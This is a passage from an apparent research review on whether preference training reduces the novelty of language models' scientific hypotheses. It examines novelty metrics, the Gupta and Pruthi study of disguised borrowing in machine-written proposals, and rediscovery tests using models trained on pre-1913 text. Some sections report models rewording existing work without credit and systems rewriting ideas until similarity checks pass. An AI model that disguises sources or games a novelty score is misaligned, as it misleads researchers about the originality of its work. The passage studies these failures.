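The survey gives some idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a model is choosing between a safe hypothesis and a bold one that seems three points more novel and two points less probable, and the two are otherwise alike. By the adoption formula, the bold one gains 0.36 points for novelty and loses 0.62 for its lower probability, so scientists would be 0.26 points less willing to adopt it. Now suppose developers used willingness to adopt as the reward, with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a reference model that gave both hypotheses equally often. If we assume, only for this illustration, that one point on the survey's scale equals one unit of reward,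 the exponential formula for preference training would make the bold hypothesis about 13 times rarer than the safe one.

The result depends heavily on what developers choose to reward, however. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model on their ratings that gives separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. Developers could combine such scores however they liked:

$$r = w_p\,p + w_f\,f + w_n\,n$$

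Using the survey's weights reproduces scientists' caution. Raising the weight on novelty from 0.12 to about 0.21 makes the two hypotheses equally likely. Raising it to 0.31, the same as the weight on probability, makes the bold one about 22 times as likely as the safe one. Experts' ratings can therefore train either a cautious model or a bold one, and a laboratory that wants long shots could ask for them openly. A model that then produced long shots would still be aligned, because it would be doing what its overseers intended.

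Scoring the three qualities separately would also remove some of scientists' preference for ideas like their own. Similarity directly affects their willingness to adopt an idea, and the quality scores would leave out that direct effect. The indirect effect would remain, because scientists also judged hypotheses like their own to be more probable and more feasible. Seniority would matter less, because a senior scientist who is less willing to adopt every idea from a model still ranks those ideas, and preference training usually needs only the ranking.

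It is harder to predict how scientists' biases towards their own ideas would add up across many raters. The biases could partly cancel out if each scientist favours a different hypothesis, but if most of them hold the accepted view, the model learns to favour it too. The survey can't show which would happen, because each author rated hypotheses about their own paper and no large group of scientists judged the same set.

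Using language models as raters would be cheaper, but it could give novelty less weight in the ratings. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research that found that reviews written by language models focus too much on technical validity, and focus less on novelty than experts' reviews do.

Changing the weights cannot correct a wrong judgement about whether an idea is true, such as the one Semmelweis's colleagues made. The experiment with finished projects suggests that this kind of error is common even in a field where ideas are fairly easy to test. Scores for proposals mostly correlated only weakly with scores for the finished work, and for the model's ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. On that evidence, a model trained to write proposals that excite reviewers would learn to favour ideas that tend to be less exciting once carried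 out.

This is still a prediction, because none of these teams used scientists' ratings to train a model to write hypotheses and then checked whether its ideas became more conventional. Rewarding ideas for their results would avoid relying on scientists' foresight, but it would take far more time. Authors in the survey took about 15 minutes to rate five hypotheses, so a scientist could rate about 2,000 in the 103 hours that one finished project took. Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the outcomes of past studies to predict results. Such a model would have a different bias, because too few of the studies that find nothing get published.

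## Measuring novelty against the existing literature

A reviewer's judgment that a hypothesis is novel mostly reflects what that reviewer has read. A literature search could in principle show whether anyone has already published the idea, but there is far more literature than anyone can look through, so researchers have built automatic tests of novelty. If these tests are unreliable, they cannot show whether post-training makes a model's ideas less new. A developer who rewards a model for doing well on an unreliable test could also train it to make old ideas look new.

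### One idea, disguised and reversed

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) estimates a language model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and measuring how similar the answers are, on the assumption that a model whose answers disagree is unsure. In 2024, Si and colleagues printed four machine-written proposals as examples in their study of research ideas, including one titled "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) showed that this proposal's method matches the 2023 paper's part by part under new names. For example, the 2023 paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how similar each pair of answers is, became a "resonance graph". The 2023 paper's authors confirmed the match.

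Three invented sentences make it easier to see what a test of novelty would do with such a case:

- Known idea: "A model's answers agree with one another more when they are right."
- Disguised copy: "High semantic resonance across sampled outputs signals factual reliability."
- New claim: "A model's answers agree with one another more when they are wrong."

Suppose nobody has published the new claim. It would be worth testing, because wherever it held, the 2023 method would rate wrong answers as the most reliable. The table gives the likely results of six common novelty tests. The entries for the search and the expert's hunt are actual results for the full "resonance" proposal, and the others are inferred from how the tests work.

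| Test | Disguised copy | New claim in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of word sequences | Looks new (wrong) | Looks copied (wrong) |
| Distance between embeddings | Looks known if the disguise is light (right) | Looks known (wrong) |
| Surprise under a language model | Looks new (wrong) | Looks familiar (wrong) |
| Search for prior work, then comparison | Looked new (wrong) | Probably looks new (right) |
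| Language model as judge | Often looks new (wrong) | Middling score (uninformative) |
| Expert hunting for the source | Source found (right) | Probably looks new (right) |

### What each test computes

The overlap test takes an idea $g$ and some known text $c$, and lists every sequence of two (or three) neighbouring words in each. If $N(x)$ is the set of sequences in a text $x$, the novelty score is

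$$1-\frac{|N(g)\cap N(c)|}{|N(g)\cup N(c)|}$$

The known idea and the new claim each contain 11 two-word sequences. They share 10, and there are 12 distinct sequences in total, so the new claim scores 1 − 10/12, or 0.17. The disguised copy shares none with the known idea, so it scores the maximum of 1, and the test wrongly ranks it as more novel than the new claim.

An embedding represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The usual novelty score is one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, so it is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. This score copes well with ordinary rewording. When Bao and colleagues checked that their research puzzles did not give away the authors' own hypotheses, they had a language model write 20,000 rephrasings of 1,000 hypotheses, and a similarity threshold of 0.82 caught 95% of the rephrasings. But these were not meant to disguise the hypotheses,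 and a deliberate disguise could lower the similarity further. The new claim differs from the known idea by only one word, so it will probably get a low novelty score even though it contradicts that idea.

Surprise is usually measured as perplexity, which depends on the probability that a language model gives to each token of the idea after reading the known text:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(g_t\mid c,\,g_{<t})\right)$$

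Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $g_{<t}$ is the part of the idea before token $t$. Suppose, with invented numbers and one token per word, that the first 11 words of the new claim each have a probability of 0.5 and the last word, "wrong", has a probability of 0.01. The new claim's perplexity is about 2.8. If each of the nine words in the disguised copy has a probability of 0.1, its perplexity is 10. The copy scores more than three times as high because all of its words are unusual, while the new claim's one surprising word is averaged with 11 more predictable ones.

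Searching for prior work is closer to what a careful researcher does. In Si and colleagues' system, a language model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, using the results of each query to write the next, until it has 100 papers or has searched ten times. The model then compares the proposal with each of the ten most relevant papers, and the system discards the proposal if any paper is substantially the same. This step removed only about 1% of proposals, and the "resonance" proposal passed it. New terminology probably causes the search to miss relevant papers, since a query about resonance graphs is unlikely to return a paper on adjacency matrices. The search would easily find the 2023 paper for the new claim, and the comparison would only have to detect that the conclusion is reversed.

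A model judge receives the idea, a scoring guide and sometimes a few related papers, and returns a score. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) cites earlier studies in which small changes in wording led such judges to classify well-established ideas as novel. Judges also tend to give most ideas similar scores, which would hide the difference between a copied idea and a new one.

Expert review works best on copied ideas, because an expert can recognise a method under a different name. But it is slow, depends on what the expert has read, and requires the expert to be looking for copying. The specialists who reviewed proposals for Si and colleagues did not notice where the "resonance" proposal came from.

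### Thirteen experts looking for sources

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts in natural language processing to assume that 50 machine-written research documents were paraphrased from existing work, and to find the originals. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with a slightly cheaper version of Si's system, on topics the experts had named as their specialities. The other 14 were four examples published by Si and ten showcase papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system.

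Experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A score of 5 meant a one-to-one match with the methods of one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three papers without credit. Only papers available by April 2024, the knowledge cutoff of the model that wrote the new proposals, counted. For every 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the source papers' authors to check the claim and adjusted the score if those authors disagreed.

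After these checks, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) had a score of 4 or 5. Including the cases in which the source's authors could not be reached raises the total to 18 (36%). Experts gave only two documents a score of 1, which means complete originality. The 12 confirmed cases included two of Si's four examples and three of the ten AI Scientist papers.

With only 50 documents, the figure of 24% could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction by chance. People who expect copying may also see it too readily, and in four cases the source's authors lowered the expert's score by two points or more. Those authors are not neutral either, since researchers can be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources.

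A more serious gap is that nobody in the study searched for the sources of human-written proposals in the same way. Researchers also reinvent one another's methods, sometimes without knowing it. The study therefore shows that a good share of machine-written ideas were not new, but it does not show that models borrow more often than people.

Borrowing casts doubt on a comparison in which reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas, by 5.64 to 4.84. If 24% of the model's ideas were borrowed, and reviewers gave these the average score but would have given them a 1 had they known the sources, the model's average would fall to about 4.5, below the researchers' average. The researchers' score would also fall if some of their ideas were borrowed, so the true order is unknown.

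Borrowing without credit also matters for alignment, because an honest research assistant would name its sources. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the rewording could be seen as adversarial behaviour, with the model having learned to disguise existing work. A simpler explanation is that the model absorbed the method in training and kept no usable record of where it came from. Asking for citations did not solve the problem in their preliminary trials, because the models mostly cited a few well-known papers. The study included no base model, so it does not show whether post-training makes borrowing more or less common.

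### Why automatic detectors miss copies

To test detectors on a larger scale, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write a disguised proposal from each of 480 papers. They used GPT-4o because Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to plagiarise. They then measured how often two models recognised the copies under different conditions.

| What the detector had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
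| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when given the source, so the main difficulty is finding the source. GPT-4o may have done better from memory because it had written the copies. Gupta and Pruthi also tested 36 of the proposals on OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million papers partly by embeddings, and Turnitin, a commercial text-matching service. Neither tool detected any of them.

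Every proposal in this test was a copy, so the test did not measure how often a detector would wrongly flag an original idea. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Gupta and Pruthi consider the test easier than real cases because each copy had a single source, although GPT-4o was told to disguise the source from experts, and an ordinary research system is not. In the confirmed real cases, Turnitin never identified the source and OpenScholar listed it once.

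### Rewriting ideas until they pass

An unreliable measure of novelty causes more trouble when a system optimises for it. *SCIMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to optimise for such a measure. Given a description of a research problem, the SciMON system suggests an idea and retrieves the 20 most similar ideas from past papers. If any of them has a cosine similarity to the suggestion above 0.6, the system shows those ideas to the language model and instructs it to propose something significantly different. It repeats this process until nothing in the collection is too similar.

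Five annotators compared the ideas before and after rewriting. In the main version, the first round made 88.9% of the ideas substantially different, but it made only 55.6% of the ideas more novel. A second round further increased the novelty of 57.8% of the ideas that went through it. Wang and colleagues found no cases where rewriting lowered novelty, but the ideas still fell well short of published work. When annotators compared ideas from two versions of the system with those in the real papers, they judged the real idea significantly more technical and innovative 85% of the time.

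An idea can become less similar to existing papers without improving much. In one example, the system worked on translating speech while someone is still talking, which requires deciding where one unit of speech ends and the next begins. It first suggested predicting pauses. After two rounds of rewriting, it proposed "Adaptive Speech Unit Boundary Detection", which added attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning, both popular techniques in the field. Wang and colleagues found that rewriting often added fashionable components, sometimes several at once. Each addition makes the text less similar to any single paper, but combining popular methods is itself conventional.

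The experiments used GPT-4 and older models, and current models may well use such feedback better. But a model that writes better could also find it easier to lower a similarity score by changing the wording, so the problem with the target would remain.

### How well the tests agree with scientists

Bao and colleagues compared automatic tests with ratings from their survey of scientists. They gave the scientists' scoring guide to three model judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension, and agreement was highest on probability, not novelty. The judges gave most hypotheses a score slightly above the middle of the nine-point scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

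The researchers then assembled 5,000 held-out pairs of hypotheses in which the same scientist had rated one as more novel than the other. A test of novelty was right about a pair if it gave that hypothesis the higher score. The overlap, embedding and perplexity measures were all right about close to 50% of the pairs, as guessing would be. So was a measure based on whether the background text implied or contradicted the hypothesis, although it might have been expected to handle a reversed claim better. Three leading general-purpose reward models were right about 47% to 51% of the pairs.

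Model judges that scored each hypothesis separately were right 30% to 43% of the time, largely because they often gave both hypotheses in a pair the same score, which counted as a mistake. When the researchers asked the judges to compare the two hypotheses directly, the judges got 53% to 61% right on novelty. But their answers changed when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question.

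These results do not show how well the measures would detect ideas that have already been published. The overlap, embedding and perplexity scores compared each hypothesis with the background and puzzle given to the model, not with the literature. The scientists' scoring guide also defined novelty as how much a hypothesis added to that material. The scientists will have drawn on their wider knowledge anyway, but a hypothesis could add a lot to a short description of a puzzle and already have been published.

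Scientists often disagree about how novel an idea is, which also limits how closely any test could match their judgments. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) analysed expert ratings of 98 ideas from the study by Si and colleagues. Two experts rating the same idea gave it the same novelty score 19.6% of the time, and their scores differed by an average of 1.8 points on a ten-point scale. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

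The paper treats the agreement between experts as a ceiling on how well an automatic method could agree with any one of them. The ceiling should be somewhat higher. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a judgement that experts share and an independent error, and that the shared part accounts for a fraction $\rho$ of the variation. Two experts' ratings then correlate at $\rho$, but a perfect measure of the shared judgement would correlate with one expert's ratings at

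$$\sqrt{\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.25, the ceiling is 0.5. If the scientists in Bao's survey were equally inconsistent, a correlation of 0.35 would be 70% of the highest possible value, instead of about a third. The survey can't be used to check their consistency because only one scientist rated each hypothesis. Inconsistent ratings would not explain why some measures were right only about half the time, since any real agreement with the scientists' shared judgement should have raised their accuracy above chance.

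### A model trained on scientists' ratings

The reward model that Bao and colleagues trained on the ratings did better. They built it from Qwen3 14B, an open language model. For each pair of hypotheses and each quality, training minimised

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-\lambda m)$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the model puts the scientist's preferred hypothesis ahead, $m$ is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, $\lambda$ sets how much that gap matters, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Without the $\lambda m$ term, this is the Bradley–Terry method used to train ordinary reward models. The extra term pushes the model to separate two hypotheses further when the scientist thought one was much better.

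The resulting model agreed with scientists about novelty 69% of the time on new pairs in biology and 64% of the time in the social sciences. For comparison, Bao and colleagues found that, among 26,731 submissions to 46 academic conferences, two reviewers agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers deserved the higher score.

No second biologist rated the hypotheses in the 5,000 pairs, so human agreement on that task is unknown. The 61% comes from different reviewers, who scored whole papers in a different setting, so it doesn't show that the model judges novelty better than people do.

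The model's prompt also included the scientist's own hypothesis. Scientists rated hypotheses like their own as less novel, so the model may have gained some of its accuracy by checking for this similarity. That check would help little with a question nobody has proposed an answer to. Still, the result shows that scientists' judgements of novelty contain patterns a model can learn.

### Whether experts are the right standard

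Grant evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, which suggests that experts dislike some kinds of novelty. This dislike would not distort their ratings of novelty if they could still recognise new ideas. The scientists in Bao's survey seem to have done so, since they preferred hypotheses like their own despite finding them less novel.

Conference reviewers seem to have been worse at separating novelty from significance. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, asked reviewers to rate each paper's "novelty and significance" together. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, selected papers that reviewers agreed were very high or very low on this scale. For technical novelty, a paper's group correctly predicted whether ICLR had accepted it 93.5% of the time.

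They then compared the reviewers' scores with those of several automatic systems. Only one did well, a model judge called RAG-Novelty that reads a paper along with summaries of related work. Its scores correlated at 0.69 with the reviewers' technical novelty scores. When Liu and Zhai replaced the summaries with those for a random other paper, the correlation was still 0.68. The correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone. Apparently the judge responded to signs of quality in the title and abstract, which also influenced the reviewers, and did not use the related work. In a separate test, it failed to detect an exact copy of the paper among its reference papers.

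A test can therefore agree closely with experts without measuring novelty. This problem affects a benchmark that Schopf and Färber built from the same conference's reviews. It contains 1,381 research ideas, each scored from 1 (everything already exists) to 5 (highly innovative), taken only from papers whose reviewers differed by at most one point. Schopf and Färber found that models gave similar reasons to the reviewers but often different scores. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) uses the benchmark's scoring to develop better judges. A judge that matched these scores more closely might be better at measuring novelty, or only better at predicting which papers reviewers like.

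Liu and Zhai propose checks that need no opinions. A paper is new only relative to some body of earlier work, so its novelty score should fall when that body comes to include what the paper contains. If $s(P,C)$ is the score of paper $P$ against a collection $C$, then adding a copy of the paper should give

$$s(P,\,C\cup\{P\}) < s(P,C)$$

A paper's novelty score should also fall when researchers add a paraphrase of it to the collection, or insert some of its claims into other papers there. Of the ten systems tested, two based on embeddings detected almost all copies and paraphrases. But when Liu and Zhai spread a quarter of a paper's claims across different papers, the two systems' scores fell for only 66% and 53% of papers. This is a serious weakness because real borrowing often draws on several sources, as in the documents that Gupta and Pruthi's experts scored 4. The checks cover only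 AI research papers, and a system can pass them and still misjudge a new idea.

General tests of creativity are even further from the scientific literature. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines eight such tests and reports results for 17 models. The tasks include listing unusual uses for a bottle, writing a program without a common technique, and solving a mathematics problem in a way that differs from the reference solutions. Another test, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a model's writing overlaps with the traceable part of its training text. Novelty scores often correlated weakly or negatively with scores for quality and diversity. One reason is that each task measures distance from something different, such as ordinary uses or known solutions. A model that is good at finding uses for a bottle may therefore be no better at finding a new hypothesis about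 a protein.

The largest commercial models were about 15% ahead of smaller open models in writing and reasoning, but had no significant lead in divergent thinking, or producing many different answers to an open question. Hou and colleagues note that developers currently focus much less on this skill in post-training. The models also differed in size and training data, so the comparison cannot show that post-training caused this pattern.

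### What a sound test would combine

Whether an idea has been published is a matter of fact, and even specialists overlook sources, so evaluators should check this by searching the literature rather than by asking experts. Experts are still needed to judge whether the idea matters. Neither a search nor an expert's opinion can establish that the idea is correct, so a sound protocol needs separate checks for prior publication, importance and correctness.

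The search should come first because it takes the least effort. New terminology can hide a copy, so it would make sense to restate each idea in the field's ordinary vocabulary before searching, and to search for its individual claims as well as the whole idea. Experts with time to hunt for sources should then examine the ideas for which the search found no match. They should also examine human-written ideas, to give a rate of borrowing for comparison, and some deliberate copies, to show how many the experts overlook. Where they find a match, the source's authors can confirm it, as in Gupta and Pruthi's study.

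Other experts, who do not know which ideas came from a model, can then judge whether the surviving ideas are interesting and important. They do not need to score novelty, so any dislike of unfamiliar ideas cannot distort the novelty measurement. That dislike can still lower their opinion of an idea's importance, so a fair protocol would also send a few ideas they disliked to the final step.

Researchers also need to find out whether the idea is right, using a proof checker in mathematics or an experiment in other fields. This step is the most expensive, but it matters because nonsense can easily be novel. Hou and colleagues point out that random words would count as very creative if quality did not matter. To learn whether post-training reduces the number of new ideas a model produces, researchers could test equal numbers of ideas from a base model and its assistant version, then count how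 many from each pass all of these steps. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

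## Tests that keep the answer out of the training data

Finding out whether a new idea is right usually takes more work than any other part of judging it. Tests based on past discoveries avoid this work, because scientists have already established that the discoveries were new at the time, important and correct. But a modern model's training data describes these discoveries, so its explanation of relativity may only be recall. A model trained only on text from before a discovery could not recall it. If such a model still produced the discovery, the idea would be new to the model even though scientists already knew it.

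This reasoning holds only if the training data contains no later text and the question doesn't give away the answer. Researchers have had trouble with both conditions.

### Hassabis's Einstein test

The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Developers would train an AI system on human knowledge up to 1911, then see whether it could find general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Zaruko's *The Einstein Test*, Hassabis described this test on 17 February 2026, in an interview during the India AI Impact Summit. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that passed would be artificial general intelligence (AGI). The idea predates the 1911 version, since *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 TIME profile of Hassabis for the "AGI Einstein test".

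In May 2026 Hassabis described a variant with an earlier cutoff. According to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, a model would get only pre-1905 knowledge and the period's puzzling experimental data, and would have to invent special relativity. He said current systems "clearly can't". The same month, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) proposed in *The Einstein Test* that AI systems be judged by whether they can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

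Whatever cutoff year a test uses, part of relativity is already in print, and the choice of year determines how much. In 1907 Einstein published his idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and Zahavy considers that kind of leap the hard part of general relativity. A system with a 1911 cutoff that had read Einstein's papers would therefore start with the most disputed step already taken. Moving the cutoff to 1905 removes that step, but Lorentz had published much of the mathematics of special relativity in 1904.

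### Models trained on old text

Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from Harvard Library's digitised books. Ordinary examples of good answers would have introduced modern knowledge, so they assembled the example answers from passages in the old books. A program rejected any answer containing words not in its source passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the".

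To look for leaks, they collected 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how surprising the model found each one:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\ln P(\text{description and year})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model gives to the text, so an unexpected event gets a high surprise score. For the historical models, surprise began to rise around the cutoff and ended up higher for later events. It stayed roughly flat for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model.

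A few leaks may not show up in an average, so the team also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. The strict score required the right year and correct details that were not in the question, while the lenient score required only the details. The table also shows results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions where guessing scores about 25%. The recall figures are for models trained to follow instructions, and the science figures are for their base models.

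| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict / lenient) | Later events recalled (strict / lenient) | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, 7.24 billion parameters | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-1900, 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Talkie-1930, 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 35.6% |

TypewriterLM recalls only 6.2% of the events it ought to know, so low leakage figures alone don't show that later text was kept out. At that rate, it would have recalled about 72 of the 1,168 later events if it had read as much about them as about earlier ones. Under strict scoring it recalled one, so little later text seems to have got into its training data.

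Even a little leakage is a problem. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running series. The catalogue dated each volume by the year its series began, so the date filter kept volumes published decades later. Scientific journals are also long-running series, and one misdated volume could contain the discovery that a test is about. Questions about famous events would probably not reveal that leak.

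Leaks are harder to prevent when books carry no dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a 983-million-parameter model trained on 12,262 classical Chinese books selected as predating 1840. Liu's first attempt dated many books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When given a nineteenth-century word for a train, the resulting model continued with "what is now called a train".

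Liu then had a modern language model re-date most of the books and trained a new model on the cleaned collection. A search using signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not relied on still found four books that may date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Liu also measured the new model's surprisal, which is higher for text the model rates as less likely. Relative to a modern model, its surprisal was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. But the rise was gradual, starting from a low point in the 1770s. It sped up in the 1820s, probably because the court records that dominate the later part of the collection stop in 1820. None of Liu's tests on the model itself revealed the late text that the search had found, so a model can pass such tests even when its training data contains text that should have been excluded.

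The two teams have shown that such models can write in period language and mostly lack knowledge of later events, but neither team tested its model on a scientific discovery.

### An attempt at quantum mechanics

Michael Hla, whom Mentat describes as a hobbyist, trained GPT-1900 on roughly 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes the aim as seeing whether the model could work out quantum mechanics on its own. It could not, though some answers came close. According to Mentat, Hla attributed these to "plausibility matching", or producing text that merely sounds like a good answer.

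A clear success would also have been hard to interpret, because GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written by modern language models, whose training data includes quantum mechanics. The failure is no more informative. GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on school science questions, so it was unlikely to find quantum mechanics regardless of how training had affected its originality.

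The weakness comes largely from the shortage of old text. Papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, although some of the books are scientific too. The training text is in English, while Einstein published in German. The tests also account for some of the apparent weakness. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of everyday reasoning questions in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the score of Qwen3 4B, a smaller modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The gap narrowed by more than half, but Qwen3 4B was still well ahead.

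### Telling a modern model to forget

Instead of using a weak model, researchers could take a strong modern one and tell it to ignore everything after a certain date. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested this approach on GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b. The hardest questions had answers that depended on a later event without naming it. When simply told to observe the cutoff, the models chose the answer that fitted it 39% to 62% of the time.

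The team then added two short steps before the answer. In self-recall, the model states its cutoff. In question-recall, it lists relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their dates. Using the steps in that order raised the success rate to between 59% and 70%, so later knowledge still affected 30% to 41% of the answers.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered success. GPT-4o's success rate on these questions fell from 51% to 25%, although gpt-oss-120b's hardly changed. Asai and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads the model to retrieve related facts from after the cutoff. On a simpler task, where Llama only had to deny that a named later event had happened, step-by-step reasoning raised its success rate from 72% to 82%. Pretending not to know a fact thus works better when the question names the fact than when the fact influences a chain of reasoning. Rediscovering relativity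 needs a long chain of reasoning, and knowledge from after the cutoff could enter at any step.

Even a perfect score would show only that the model's answers were consistent with ignorance. A physicist who pretends not to know relativity can still steer towards it, and a model can do the same without intending to cheat. In the Lila Sciences experiments on withheld knowledge, a model told to pretend it lacked the knowledge was less original than models that really lacked it.

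### Disguising the episode

Researchers can also try to stop the model from recognising the problem, without changing what the model knows. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's terminology and ask models to reconstruct the solution.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small experiment that measures how much recognizing the material helps a model. The experiment gave a model with 20 billion parameters two rival accounts of a scientific problem and asked which one reinterpreted the existing description. In one episode, the rivals were Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, an undetectable medium that was supposed to fill space. Each episode had three versions. The first kept the real names, the second replaced every name, and the third also removed the statistics on how well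 each account fitted the data. Each figure comes from 12 attempts per episode, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Episode | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust dimming distant stars | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
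| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five episodes | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model did well when it could recognise the episode and no better than chance overall when it could not. Replacing the names did not disguise relativity, because its algebra contains the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$, which is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Without relativity, accuracy with the names replaced drops to 35% (17 of 48 answers correct). The paper concludes that, on these episodes, the model behaved as though it was recalling rather than judging.

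The two constructed episodes had no history for the model to remember, yet replacing the names in them cut accuracy from 83% to 25%. Meaningful names must therefore help in some other way, perhaps by making the problem easier to follow. The paper notes that renaming things changes how well models do school arithmetic. The experiment was also very small and used one fairly small model, and choosing between two finished theories is much easier than inventing one.

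### Papers published after the cutoff

Testing models on discoveries too recent for them to have read about, as Wolf suggested, requires neither a historical model nor a disguise. Cui (2026) did something similar in *InquiTree*, turning each of 30 neuroscience papers into a tree of questions, studies and results. An AI agent proposes a question, designs a study, sees a result and decides whether to repeat the study, move on or draw conclusions. A judge model compares those conclusions with the paper's and gives credit only to the extent that the agent had seen the supporting results.

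GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse on papers published after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones. The fifth model, DeepSeek-R1, did not. Cui takes the drop as a sign that some of the models' apparent skill comes from memory.

That may be right, but the exception counts against it. The listed cutoffs of DeepSeek-R1 and o3 are only a month apart, in mid-2024, so almost the same papers fell before and after each model's cutoff. If memory explained the drop, or if later papers were simply harder, both models should have shown it. With 30 papers, much of the result could be due to chance. A better check would use papers that appeared between two models' cutoffs. Papers from late 2024, for example, could be in Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data but not in GPT-5's.

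InquiTree also rewards agents for following the authors' path. If a proposed question does not resemble one in the paper, the program rejects it and gives a hint, and the fourth hint states the intended step. An agent with a better idea than the authors' would lose time by proposing it.

Another of Cui's results bears on Wolf's complaint about yes-men. Cui sometimes gave the agents a plausible but false result to see whether they would ask to repeat the study. Many models judged the false results at about chance level when shown them in isolation, and could do even worse in the middle of a project. Cui attributes the drop to the burden of a long task. The experiment had no base models for comparison, so it cannot show whether post-training made the agents too trusting.

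### One historical corpus, with and without preference training

No rediscovery test has compared a preference-trained model with the same model before that training. A suitable experiment would start with one base model trained on text up to a fixed date. Researchers would train one copy only to imitate good answers from the period, and give a second copy both that training and preference training. All three versions would get the same puzzles and number of attempts, with prompts suited to each version.

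Modern raters could ruin this experiment by supplying the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the imitation-trained copy proposes the right theory once in 10,000 answers, and that raters who know the theory is right give it 0.5 more reward than its rivals. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, ideal preference training makes the theory about $e^5$, or 148, times as likely relative to its rivals, so it appears about once in 70 answers. Preference training would then seem to have made the model better at discovery. Researchers could avoid this by collecting ratings only on unrelated subjects, or by using a judge model trained on the same old text. That judge would probably reproduce the period's prejudices, which is useful here because a working scientist's raters also have the prejudices of their own time.

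Testers also need to choose the puzzles carefully. If a tester picks the drift in Mercury's orbit out of everything that physicists before Einstein could not explain, and asks for a new theory of gravity, the tester has already done part of Einstein's work. A fairer test would use open problems as writers of the time described them, including many that turned out to have ordinary explanations.

The test would need many discoveries, because the result from a single famous one could easily be misleading. Suppose the imitation-trained copy finds a typical discovery once in 1,000 attempts and the preference-trained copy once in 5,000. With 1,000 attempts, the first has a 63% chance of finding it at least once and the second an 18% chance. Over 50 such discoveries, the first would be expected to find about 32 and the second about 9. The discoveries could be modest ones, since most scientific work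 is modest.

With today's historical models, all three versions would probably score close to zero, so comparing them would be uninformative. A later cutoff would help, because recent decades offer far more text and plenty of discoveries to test. Luo and colleagues cite families of models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024, built mainly for financial forecasting. However, a later cutoff also increases the risk of leaks, because modern web pages often change after their stated date.

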